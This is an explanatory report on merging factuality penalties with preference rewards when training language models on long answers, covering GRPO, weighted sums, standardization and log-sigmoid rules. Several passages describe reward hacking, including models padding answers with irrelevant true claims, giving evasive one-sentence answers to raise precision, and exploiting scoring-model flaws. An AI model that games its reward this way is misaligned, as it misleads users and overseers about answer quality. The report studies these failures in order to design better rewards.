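# Combining factuality penalties with preference rewards for long-form answers

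## The two scores and why one signal is needed

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible continuations. Its answer to a question about a person, a disease or a historical event may run to several paragraphs and contain dozens of factual statements, some true and some false. Developers who want to improve such answers can grade them in two ways. Checking the statements against evidence gives a factuality score. They can also ask a person, or a model that stands in for one, how good the answer is as a whole, which gives a preference score.

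The factuality score and the preference score can disagree, and the standard training methods accept only one number per answer. Training therefore needs a merge rule, a function that turns the two scores into a single training signal. Researchers have tried weighted sums, thresholds, all-or-nothing rewards and several other functions, and each favors a somewhat different kind of answer.

### How a model learns from one number

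In reinforcement learning, a language model receives a question and samples an answer, and a scoring program assigns that answer a number, called the reward. An update then makes high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable, and the cycle repeats over thousands of questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with the textbook case, in which an agent such as a thermostat takes many actions and can receive a reward after each one. For a language model, the whole answer usually counts as a single action with a single reward. If a 600-word biography contains one wrong date, that reward doesn't identify the date as the error.

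In symbols, the training procedure tries to

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is the question, y is an answer sampled from the model π, r is the reward, and E is the average over questions and sampled answers. The second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the trained model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers sampled from the trained model. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows when the trained model often produces text that had low probability under the reference. The coefficient β sets how strong the penalty is.

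Developers use the penalty despite this drawback because the reward is usually a stand-in for what they want. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain that a learned scoring model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, and the penalty keeps the trained model's output close to that text. Where a simple rule can verify the answer, as in mathematics, they drop the penalty. Lambert reproduces an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) that shows the danger. Bai's team split a set of human comparisons in two, trained a scoring model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that scoring model no longer carried over to the other one. This kind of failure, in which the training reward goes up without any improvement in what its designers wanted to measure,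 is called reward hacking.

A popular algorithm for the update step is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model samples a group of G answers, and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for answer i:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

Answers above the group's average become more probable and answers below it less so. The original version also divides A_i by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers earn the same reward. Suppose one of eight answers earns 1 and the other seven earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division roughly triples every advantage, and the successful answer's advantage rises from 0.875 to about 2.65. In a group that splits four and four, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division only doubles the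 advantages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses a similar 7–1 split to explain the effect. Liu and colleagues call it a difficulty bias and remove the division. Lambert notes that the model may have the most to learn from a hard question on which a single sample succeeds, and that removing the division weakens that signal.

Liu and colleagues found a second bias, which matters more for long answers. GRPO averages the loss over an answer's tokens, so a long bad answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short bad one. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both biases.

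A merge rule affects advantages only through the reward gaps between answers to the same question. Adding ten points to every answer in the group changes no advantage, and with the division in place, neither does doubling every reward. The rule must also give each answer a single reward on a common scale, because the subtraction requires it. If one answer is more accurate and another is more pleasant to read, neither has a positive or negative advantage until someone decides how much accuracy to trade for a given amount of pleasantness.

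### The factuality score

Most automatic factuality scores for long answers come from the same procedure:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each a single checkable statement. T is the number of claims.
2. A search engine or a retrieval program looks up evidence for each claim.
3. A language model reads the evidence and labels the claim supported or unsupported. S is the number of supported claims.
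4. The program computes S/T, the factual precision of the answer.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern by checking the individual claims in biographies against Wikipedia. It used claims rather than sentences as the unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. In the paper's illustration, one biography has a precision of 66.7% and another 10%, but a rule requiring every claim to be supported would give both zero. Human annotators put the precision of biographies ChatGPT wrote in 2023 at 58%.

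SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extended the idea beyond biographies. It searches Google instead of Wikipedia, replaces vague references in claims with specific ones ("his films" becomes a named actor's films) and tries to discard claims that are not worth checking. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that both earlier methods extract everything, including opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. It reads each sentence with its neighbours to identify what pronouns refer to, then checks each claim against up to ten search results.

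A claim marked "unsupported" may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the annotators marked 55% as supported and only 2.8% as contradicted. For nearly all the rest, the evidence was inconclusive. VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims in one category, so a model in training loses as much credit for an obscure true claim as for an invented one. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labelled 300 claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but on only 65% of those it rejected. Scores also depend on the choice of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the open web, precision fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote at length.

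Fact-checking answers used to be too slow for live training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that the original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer, while their parallel version takes under five seconds.

Precision ignores how much an answer contains. The usual patch adds a recall term. True recall would need a list of every relevant fact, which nobody has, so SAFE substitutes a target number K of supported claims:

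P = S/T, R = min(1, S/K), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low, and an answer with no supported claims scores zero. The number of supported claims, S, is used on its own as the measure of an answer's detail. Song and colleagues set K, for each type of question, to the median number of claims that the tested models produced. K therefore depends on which models were tested, and Amatya and colleagues found that a different pool of models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

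### The preference score

The preference score starts from comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and developers then train a scoring model to predict the picks. The standard assumption behind that training, the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of answer i beating answer j depends only on the difference between their scores:

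P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

With equal scores the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scoring model to make the picks that people actually made as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all the pairs. (A related method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the pairs themselves and skips the separate scorer.)

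Preference reward scores have no natural zero because only the differences between them matter. Lambert points out that adding a constant to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. Factual precision runs from 0, when none of an answer's claims are supported, to 1, when all of them are. The two scores are in different units, so anyone who adds them must choose how much reward a given change in precision is worth.

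A language model can also judge answers directly when prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Either way, the result is a score for overall quality, written here as q.

### Why neither score is enough

An answer with a single true claim has perfect precision, since S = 1 and T = 1. When Min and colleagues introduced the measure, they warned that a model that abstains often or states fewer facts may score higher. They also found that errors become more frequent towards the end of an answer, so stopping early tends to raise precision. Amatya and colleagues later tested a training method that produced one-sentence biographies with an average of 0.4 supported claims. The resulting model had the highest precision of the six they compared, and the lowest F1@K.

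F1@K closes that loophole but leaves another open, since an answer can contain many true claims that don't address the question. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. True claims that don't address the question are filler claims. Chen and colleagues also describe the extreme case, a model that answers every prompt with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

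A preference score would catch the recited article at once, but it can miss a wrong date in the ninth paragraph. This is partly because annotators often prefer a fluent or confident answer even when it is incorrect, according to *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), and a scoring model trained on their choices will learn the same preference. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found that an automatic judge alone also gave only a limited assessment of factuality.

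*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on long text. It tests scoring models on 1,816 items in five categories: question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. The answers come from more than 15 language models. For every category except reasoning, GPT-4o wrote grading criteria for each question and graded the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the chosen answer beat three rejected ones. A scoring model gets one of these items right only if it ranks the chosen answer above all three. Each reasoning item pairs one correct solution with one incorrect one.

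The best of more than 20 scoring models was Skywork-Reward-V2, a small dedicated classifier, at 74.9%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 74.6%. On question answering, the category closest to this report's subject, two Skywork classifiers scored above 85%, while every other model in the published ranking scored between 46% and 62%. General-purpose models did much worse when they graded each answer separately than when they saw all the candidates side by side. GPT-4o dropped from 60.9% to 41.1%, partly because it often gave two answers the same grade and the benchmark counts a tie as a miss. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which needs a separate score for each answer.

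These percentages measure agreement with two other language models, not with people, and the answers differ in many ways besides accuracy. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second, cleaner test. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 questions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. For every 1,000 tokens, they inserted false information into one copy of the answer and a similar but true statement at the same place in the other copy. The scoring model only had to prefer the copy without the errors. A parallel set used harmful content instead of factual errors.

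GPT-4o did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally got worse as answers grew longer, even though longer answers contained more errors to notice. It was weakest when the error was in the middle. The other model tested, an older Skywork classifier, handled longer answers better, but its accuracy depended heavily on the error's position and was higher near the end. Huang and colleagues suspect that this comes from its training pairs, which share the question at the start and differ only in what follows. Only two models were tested, and the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, so newer judges may well do better. Still, a language model trained against either of these two would be penalized less for some errors than for others purely because of where they appeared in the answer.

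### Four answers to one question

The table below illustrates the conflict with four answers to the same question. The numbers are invented, F1@K uses K = 20, and q ranges from 0 to 1. The last column shows whether a judge prefers the answer to a fixed reference answer, because some merge rules use only that yes-or-no verdict.

| Answer | S | T | Precision S/T | F1@20 | q | Beats the reference? |
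|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accurate | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.6 | yes |
| B, rich with errors | 27 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.8 | yes |
| C, evasive | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.1 | no |
| D, padded with true irrelevant claims | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.2 | no |

A, C and D tie for the highest precision, and B has the lowest. D has the highest F1@20, while B has the highest preference score. The order of A and B under F1@K also depends on K, because A rises to 1.00 and overtakes B when K is lowered from 20 to 10.

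Hardly anyone would pick C or D as the best answer, but choosing between A and B is harder. B has more than twice as many true claims as A, but it also has three that the evidence does not support, and the reader cannot tell which three. Someone looking up a drug dose would probably want A. Someone collecting leads that they will check anyway might reasonably choose B.

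## Weighted sums

The simplest merge rule multiplies one score by a constant and adds it to the other:

r = P + w·q

Here P is factual precision, q is the preference score and w is a weight that the developer picks. An answer that gains one point of q can lose w points of precision and keep the same reward. With w = 0.5, a gain of 0.2 in q offsets a loss of 0.1 in precision, which is three more unsupported claims in an answer of thirty claims.

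Those are the differences between A and B, the accurate and the error-rich answer in the invented example. A scores 1 + 0.6w and B scores 0.9 + 0.8w, so they are equal at w = 0.5 and B scores higher above that. The evasive answer C (1 + 0.1w) outscores B while w is below about 0.14, and the padded answer D (1 + 0.2w) outscores B while w is below about 0.17. Training with a very small preference weight would therefore favor a single safe sentence over a rich answer with three mistakes.

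A plain sum puts no limit on compensation, where a high score on one measure makes up for a low score on the other. At w = 1, B would tie with A if six of its thirty claims were unsupported, and at w = 2 it would tie if twelve were. Once w passes 2.5, an answer with no supported claims beats A if the judge gives it a perfect q of 1. Nobody would choose that weight on purpose when both scores run from 0 to 1, but if a preference model's raw scores run over ten points, a weight as small as 0.25 has the same effect as 2.5 does here.

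The penalty for a single error also depends on the length of the answer, even though an error such as a wrong drug dose does the reader the same harm in a short answer as in a long one. One unsupported claim among ten lowers precision by 0.1, while one among forty lowers it by 0.025. At w = 0.5, the judge's score must be 0.2 higher to offset the error in the short answer, but only 0.05 higher in the long one.

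In practice developers choose w by training several models with different weights and looking at what comes out.

### Precision, detail and a judge's verdict

The most informative experiment of this kind on long answers is the one by Chen and colleagues, which appeared in August 2025 and later at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Their reward has three terms:

r = S/(T+1) + λ·log(1+S) + μ·[judge prefers the answer to the reference]

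The bracket equals 1 if the judge prefers the answer and 0 if not. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on the judge's verdict. A response that breaks the required format, written reasoning followed by the answer, gets −1 regardless of its content.

The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero. Amatya and colleagues point out that it also makes the term grow with the number of claims when precision stays the same. The term is 0.5 for one true claim, 0.923 for twelve and 0.976 for forty, so the evasive answer C loses most of its attraction before any detail bonus is added.

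A little algebra shows when one more claim pays. If the claim has probability p of being supported, adding it raises the expected value of the first term when

p > S/(T+1)

For answer A the threshold is 92%. For an answer with 24 supported and 22 unsupported claims, close to the untrained model's average in this experiment, it is about 51%, so adding nearly any claim that is more likely true than false improves the score. The detail term lowers the threshold further. With λ = 0.1, the threshold for adding a thirteenth claim to answer A is 84%.

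The judge for the third term is the model as it was before training. It writes its own answer to the question, compares that with the new one and picks a winner. It is instructed to ignore length and not to try to verify facts, which leaves fact-checking to VeriScore. The reward for a win is the same whatever the margin. Chen and colleagues wanted a guardrail that would show whether training was making answers less helpful than the original model's, and a binary result is enough for that.

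They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 7,000 questions written by a larger model, Llama 4, such as how a credit card's interest calculation works. For 3,000 of the questions, they had the small model write ten answers each, then trained it to imitate the most precise one. They used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and sampled four answers per question. This stage used 72 processors, 32 of them only for extracting and checking claims.

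The table gives the results, averaged over six sets of test questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
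| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, verdict | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, detail, verdict | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| Precision, detail, verdict | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims and cut unsupported ones by more than half, without making the answers shorter, but GPT-4o still judged them worse than the originals. Adding a tiny detail term improved both precision and detail, but the win rate dropped to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the model had been adding correct but general statements that were less relevant to the question. The early answer about Leon Wildes that drifted into immigration law is an extreme example.

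Adding the judge's verdict fixed most of this. Compared with rewarding precision alone, it raised the win rate by almost 11 points, while precision fell by only 1.6 points and each answer had one fewer supported claim. Raising λ to 0.1 undid much of the gain. The model produced 88% more supported claims than the untrained one, but it made more errors than under any other training setting, and its win rate fell below 50% again.

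The formula gives a similar picture when applied to the four invented answers:

| λ | μ | A, accurate | B, rich with errors | C, evasive | D, padded | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.923 | 0.871 | 0.500 | 0.976 | D |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.949 | 0.904 | 0.507 | 1.013 | D |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.023 | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.976 | A |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.049 | 1.004 | 0.507 | 1.013 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.280 | 1.304 | 0.569 | 1.347 | D |

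The padded answer ranks first in exactly the three settings where the real model's win rate was below 50%. The example matches the real results only in direction, because its numbers are made up and four samples from one model will rarely differ this much. D leads A by only 0.05 in the first term, so a verdict worth 0.1 is enough to put A ahead. The detail term adds 1.15λ to D's lead, and once λ exceeds about 0.04, that lead is larger than the verdict's 0.1.

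A and B both beat the reference, so they get the same bonus whatever the value of μ. Which one scores higher therefore depends only on λ, and B overtakes A at about λ = 0.07. This is consistent with the last row of the ablation, where unsupported claims rise from 12.8 to 17.0.

Chen and colleagues consider both λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 with μ = 0.1 reasonable, depending on whether one wants focused or fuller answers, and used λ = 0 for their main model. That model's win rate averaged 54.4%, ranging from 47.1% to 65.2% across question sets. Language models graded all the answers, but the final tests used different checking models and a much stronger judge than the training did, so the gains are not just due to quirks of the training judge. It is less clear how well the gains carry over to other setups. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with a tenth of the published steps, precision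 rose only slightly and the number of supported claims fell.

### Why the written weight misleads

It is tempting to read μ = 0.1 as "preference counts for a tenth as much as precision". The advantages say otherwise. For the plain sum, subtracting the group's mean gives

A_i = (P_i − mean P) + w·(q_i − mean q)

A term that is identical for every answer in the group drops out, however large its weight. Otherwise its influence depends on its weight times its spread. Let s_P and s_q be the standard deviations of the two scores within a group. The effective weight of preference relative to precision is then

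w_eff = w · s_q / s_P

Suppose the preference reward q has weight w = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the precision of the answers to a question has a standard deviation of 0.03, the effective weight is 1, and preference matters as much as precision. If precision has a standard deviation of 0.3, the effective weight is 0.1, even though w is the same.

In Chen and colleagues' reward, the yes-or-no verdict has no influence when it is the same for all four sampled answers in a group. If each answer has an even chance of beating the reference, this happens in one group out of eight. If the chance is 90%, it happens in about two groups out of three. The verdict therefore has influence less often as the model gets better at beating the reference, even though μ stays at 0.1. This may be desirable if the verdict is meant as a guardrail. In Amatya and colleagues' retraining, the factuality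 term dominated the verdict.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, adds a different distortion, because it cancels the weight on the judge's verdict when the answers are equally precise. If the judge approves one of four such answers, the rewards, leaving out the part they share, are (0, 0, 0, 0.1) with a verdict weight of 0.1 and (0, 0, 0, 1) with a weight of 1. Without the division, the approved answer's advantage is 0.075 with the smaller weight and 0.75 with the larger. With the division, the approved answer gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58 at either weight.

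This happens in groups where only the lightly weighted term varies. Where precision also varies, the division scales both terms equally, so their ratio doesn't change. Over a whole training run, though, a preference term meant as a tiebreaker gets a full-sized update whenever the answers in a group tie on precision. Chen and colleagues' version has no division, so the weight stays at 0.1.

One response is to put the scores on a common scale before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, standardize each reward within the group, add the results with their weights, and then standardize once more across the whole training batch:

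A_i = w_1·(r_1i − mean r_1)/s_1 + w_2·(r_2i − mean r_2)/s_2

Their main complaint about the ordinary procedure is that it discards information. If there are two yes-or-no rewards and two sampled answers, one of which fails both tests, GRPO gives the other answer the same advantage whether it passes one test or both. With separate standardization, passing both tests gives it twice the advantage of passing one. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn musical scores into programs, adopts the method for a related reason, which is that a reward with high variance can dominate the sum regardless of the intended weights.

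Standardizing still trades q against precision, but at a rate set by the sampled answers. For the four invented answers and w = 1, the plain sum puts B first with 1.7, ahead of A with 1.6. Standardizing each score first gives A 1.19, D −0.21, B −0.42 and C −0.56, so B drops to third. Three of the four answers have perfect precision, so the spread of precision is small and B's shortfall of 0.1 becomes large when standardized. One point of q now offsets only 0.15 points of precision, and w would have to exceed 3.3 before B overtook A. A group with a wider spread of precision would give a different rate. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more generally that this kind of normalization still weights the rewards implicitly.

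Standardizing can also amplify noise. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's pipeline twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. If four answers are equally accurate and their measured precision differs only because of this variation between runs, standardizing enlarges the differences to the size of real ones.

There is decent experimental evidence for separate standardization, but it comes from other tasks. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, separate standardization raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. They also tried plain GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, as Chen and colleagues do. Accuracy was 29.3%, and the model never learned the format.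 The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the format reward may have been too small to have much effect without rescaling, though Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training more generally. Dropping the division preserves the weights as written, which helps only if they suit the scales of the rewards.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, used the same idea to train a model to write pieces of several thousand words. They scored length, writing quality and format, then averaged the three scores after normalizing each within its group so that length or format would not outweigh quality just because its scores were larger. They acknowledge that the preference model behind the quality score does not cover detailed factual accuracy. A factuality score could be added to the average as a fourth term, but the study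 did not have to choose a weight for one.

Even when rewards are on a common scale, changing a weight may have little effect if one reward is much easier to earn. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The model reached a nearly perfect length score in about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of answers to a hard test that ran over the limit by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 with separate standardization. The model exceeded the limit clearly more often only when the weight was cut to 0.25. This fits a proof by Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that, in a simplified setting, sums that treat two rewards alike end up favoring the easier one.

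### A small preference term beside several factual ones

A sum can also include several factuality scores, with preference as a minor component. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a reward, developed at Baidu. The goal was to get a model to state more of what it already knows without inventing the rest, while avoiding slow web searches during training.

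So they did the checking in advance. For each of about 13,000 questions, the untrained model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote eight answers. A program extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia, and the important supported ones became a checklist of about eleven facts per question. The supported and refuted claims also served as training data for a classifier that estimates, without looking anything up, whether a claim is true. During reinforcement learning, the total reward was

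r = κ·recall + γ·checklist precision + μ·truthfulness + 0.1·preference + length penalty + format penalty

Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the share of the checklist facts mentioned in the answer that are stated correctly. Truthfulness is the classifier's average score over every claim in the answer, including those outside the checklist. The three weights κ, γ and μ add up to 1. The preference score comes from a small model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The length penalty starts at 850 tokens and reaches −1 at 2,048. A badly formatted answer loses one point.

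The preference term has a fairly large influence for one that looks minor. With the weights that worked best, a quarter each for recall and checklist precision and a half for truthfulness, a one-point lead in preference offsets a fall of 0.2 in average truthfulness. If the preference model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred.

The training curves also show that preference was not negligible. Over the run, the preference score rose from about 0.1 to 0.8, which added 0.07 to the reward at a weight of 0.1. Truthfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.95, which added 0.05 at a weight of 0.5. Recall rose from 0.4 to 0.75 and added about 0.09. These are changes over time, and the spread within groups could differ. The average answer settled at around 700 tokens, just below the length at which the penalty begins.

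The ablation varied only the three factual weights. The first column of results is precision on biographies, measured with FActScore. The other two columns show how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model to the untrained one on LongFact and Factory. LongFact is a set of questions about people and things, and Factory is a set of especially hard factual questions.

| Recall (κ) | Checklist precision (γ) | Truthfulness (μ) | Biography precision | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
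|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | | 46.8% | – | – |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 48.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 55.7% | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 57.5% | 95.4% | 70.3% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 61.2% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 69.5% | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 69.6% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Moving weight from the checklist to truthfulness steadily raised precision, up to a point. Win rates dropped when the last of the weight on recall was removed. With truthfulness as the only factual term, recall on a third set of questions fell from 0.66 to 0.37, and on the hard questions the judge preferred the untrained model's answers 85% of the time. Only the three factual weights had changed, so the preference term still had its usual weight of 0.1, but it did not prevent the collapse.

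No run changes only the preference term, so its own contribution is unknown. In the closest experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a version of the model already trained to follow instructions. They removed the preference reward, kept the length penalty and relied on a KL penalty to preserve writing quality. The win rate against the starting model was 97.6% on LongFact and 67.1% on Factory, and biography precision rose from 61.1% to 65.0%. With a good starting model and a KL penalty, the recall term may achieve most of what the preference score was meant to.

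Their win rates are not comparable with Chen and colleagues'. They describe their judge as ranking answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which favors longer, fuller answers. One of their baselines, which used only FActScore precision as the factual reward, won 29.6% of comparisons on LongFact. Adding a term for the number of claims raised that to 70.3%. In Chen and colleagues' ablation, adding a detail term to precision lowered the win rate, and the difference between the judges surely explains part of this disagreement.

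### A preference model with added checkers

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, approached the sum from the opposite end. They started with an ordinary preference model, ArmoRM, and attached programs that check things it tends to miss. Their system, RewardAgent, computes

r = preference + factuality + instruction-following

with every weight set to 1. A language model first reads the question and decides which checks apply. The factuality checker saves effort by comparing two answers at a time. It lists the factual points on which they differ, gathers evidence on those points alone and gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The instruction checker looks for hard requirements, such as a word limit, and writes a short Python program to test each one.

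Here, too, equally weighted scores can have unequal influence. If one answer gets a factual score of 1 and its rival gets 0, the rival ranks higher only if its preference score is more than one point higher. If ArmoRM's scores vary little, the sum could behave almost like a rule that ranks answers by factual score and uses preference only to break ties. Peng and colleagues leave other weights, including ones that adapt to the question, for later work.

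They tested the quality of the checkers by keeping the sum and replacing each checker with a single request to a language model to score the answer. The table gives the percentage of answer pairs that the version built on GPT-4o mini ranked correctly. The pairs in RM-Bench and JudgeBench test factual correctness or knowledge, and those in IFBench test instruction following.

| Version | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
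|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.1% | 68.2% | 75.5% |
| Factuality checker replaced | 54.0% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| Instruction checker replaced | 74.7% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Both replaced | 55.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% |

ArmoRM alone gets about 55.7% on the same RM-Bench pairs, so adding a language model's overall impression did not help there, while adding a proper check of the disputed facts gained 17 points. When the much weaker Llama3-8B ran the checks, the factuality checker still made a difference of more than 14 points on RM-Bench but hardly any on JudgeBench (52.9% against 51.6%, where guessing gives 50%). Because a weighted sum depends on the quality of its component scores, no choice of w would have made up for a poor factual score.

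The GPT-4o mini version did worse when it used a search engine instead of the model's memory. The largest drop was on JudgeBench, where accuracy fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results included irrelevant material.

Peng and colleagues also used the sum to train a model. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair for direct preference optimization. This method uses only the ranking, so doubling every reward would not change the training, but the relative weights of factuality and preference still affect which answers score highest and lowest. They made one set of pairs with ArmoRM's scores and another with those of the Llama-based RewardAgent.

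Training on ArmoRM's pairs lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a trivia test, from 54.8% to 51.6%, while training on RewardAgent's pairs raised it to 55.3%. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 44.4% with ArmoRM's pairs and to 48.5% with RewardAgent's. The two models scored 6.0 and 6.1 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation, so the added checks did not visibly reduce general quality. However, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA call for short answers, and an answer with one fact leaves little room for the trade-off between detail, padding and precision that determined Chen and colleagues' results.

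## Soft conjunctions and constraints

Two other approaches limit how much a good score can offset a bad one in a weighted sum, without a hard cutoff. A soft conjunction applies a nonlinear function to each score before adding them, so that the worse score has more influence. A constraint keeps the ordinary sum but adjusts the penalty's weight during training until the average error rate falls below a chosen limit. Both come mostly from work on making chatbots helpful and harmless, and few researchers have applied them to factual accuracy.

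### The log-sigmoid sum

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, began with what the combined reward should achieve. They wanted answers that are good on every property at once, and they call an answer good on a property if people would prefer it, on that property, to a reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is

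P(good on i) = σ(r_i − r_i_ref), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_i is the answer's score on property i and r_i_ref is the reference answer's score.

The next step uses a known result about training with a KL penalty. If the reward is u and the penalty has strength β, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · e^(u/β)

When β = 1 and u = log P(good), the exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves π_ref(y|x) · P(good). By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of the reference model's answers if we keep only the good ones, which is the stated goal. Other values of β make this filter stricter or looser.

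With two properties, u has to be the log of the probability that the answer is good on both. The separate scores don't determine that probability, so Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given question and answer, the two judgments are independent. The probabilities then multiply and their logarithms add:

u = log σ(r_1 − r_1_ref) + log σ(r_2 − r_2_ref)

Their example compares two answers. The first beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each property, and the second does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw Bradley–Terry scores are 2.20 and 2.20 for the first answer and −0.20 and 4.60 for the second, so both sum to about 4.4. After the transformation, the first has a joint probability of 0.81 and the second about 0.45. With β = 1, training favors the first by about 1.8 to 1, provided the reference model was equally likely to write either.

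The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so a small gain in raw score raises the total 55 times as much on a property where the answer has a 45% chance of being good as on one where it has a 99% chance. The relative weight of the two properties therefore depends on the answer, whereas a weighted sum fixes it in advance. Each term is at most zero, so the total cannot exceed the log of the smaller probability. An answer with a 30% chance of being good on accuracy cannot outrank one with a 60% chance on both properties, however well written it is. Far below both references, though, log σ(z) is nearly equal to z, and the rule behaves like a plain sum, where a large enough gain on one property can offset any loss on the other.

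### Results for helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained one scoring model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness on public comparisons from Anthropic, then trained PaLM 2 to score well on both. They compared the rule with the best of nine weighted sums, each using different weights. An answer counted as a success if a larger scoring model, not used in training, rated it above the starting model's median answer on both properties.

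The log-sigmoid sum beat the best weighted sum at every strength of the KL penalty. The gap was widest when the penalty was weak, because models trained on the weighted sum then began to exploit flaws in the scoring models. The log-sigmoid sum also did better when the trained model stayed close to the starting one. There was little exploitation to prevent in that case, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the conjunction itself. The log-sigmoid sum also beat the weighted sum without any training, when they sampled up to 191 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest combined score.

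In separate runs with only one property, the transformation reduced the use of two shortcuts for raising the score: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional.

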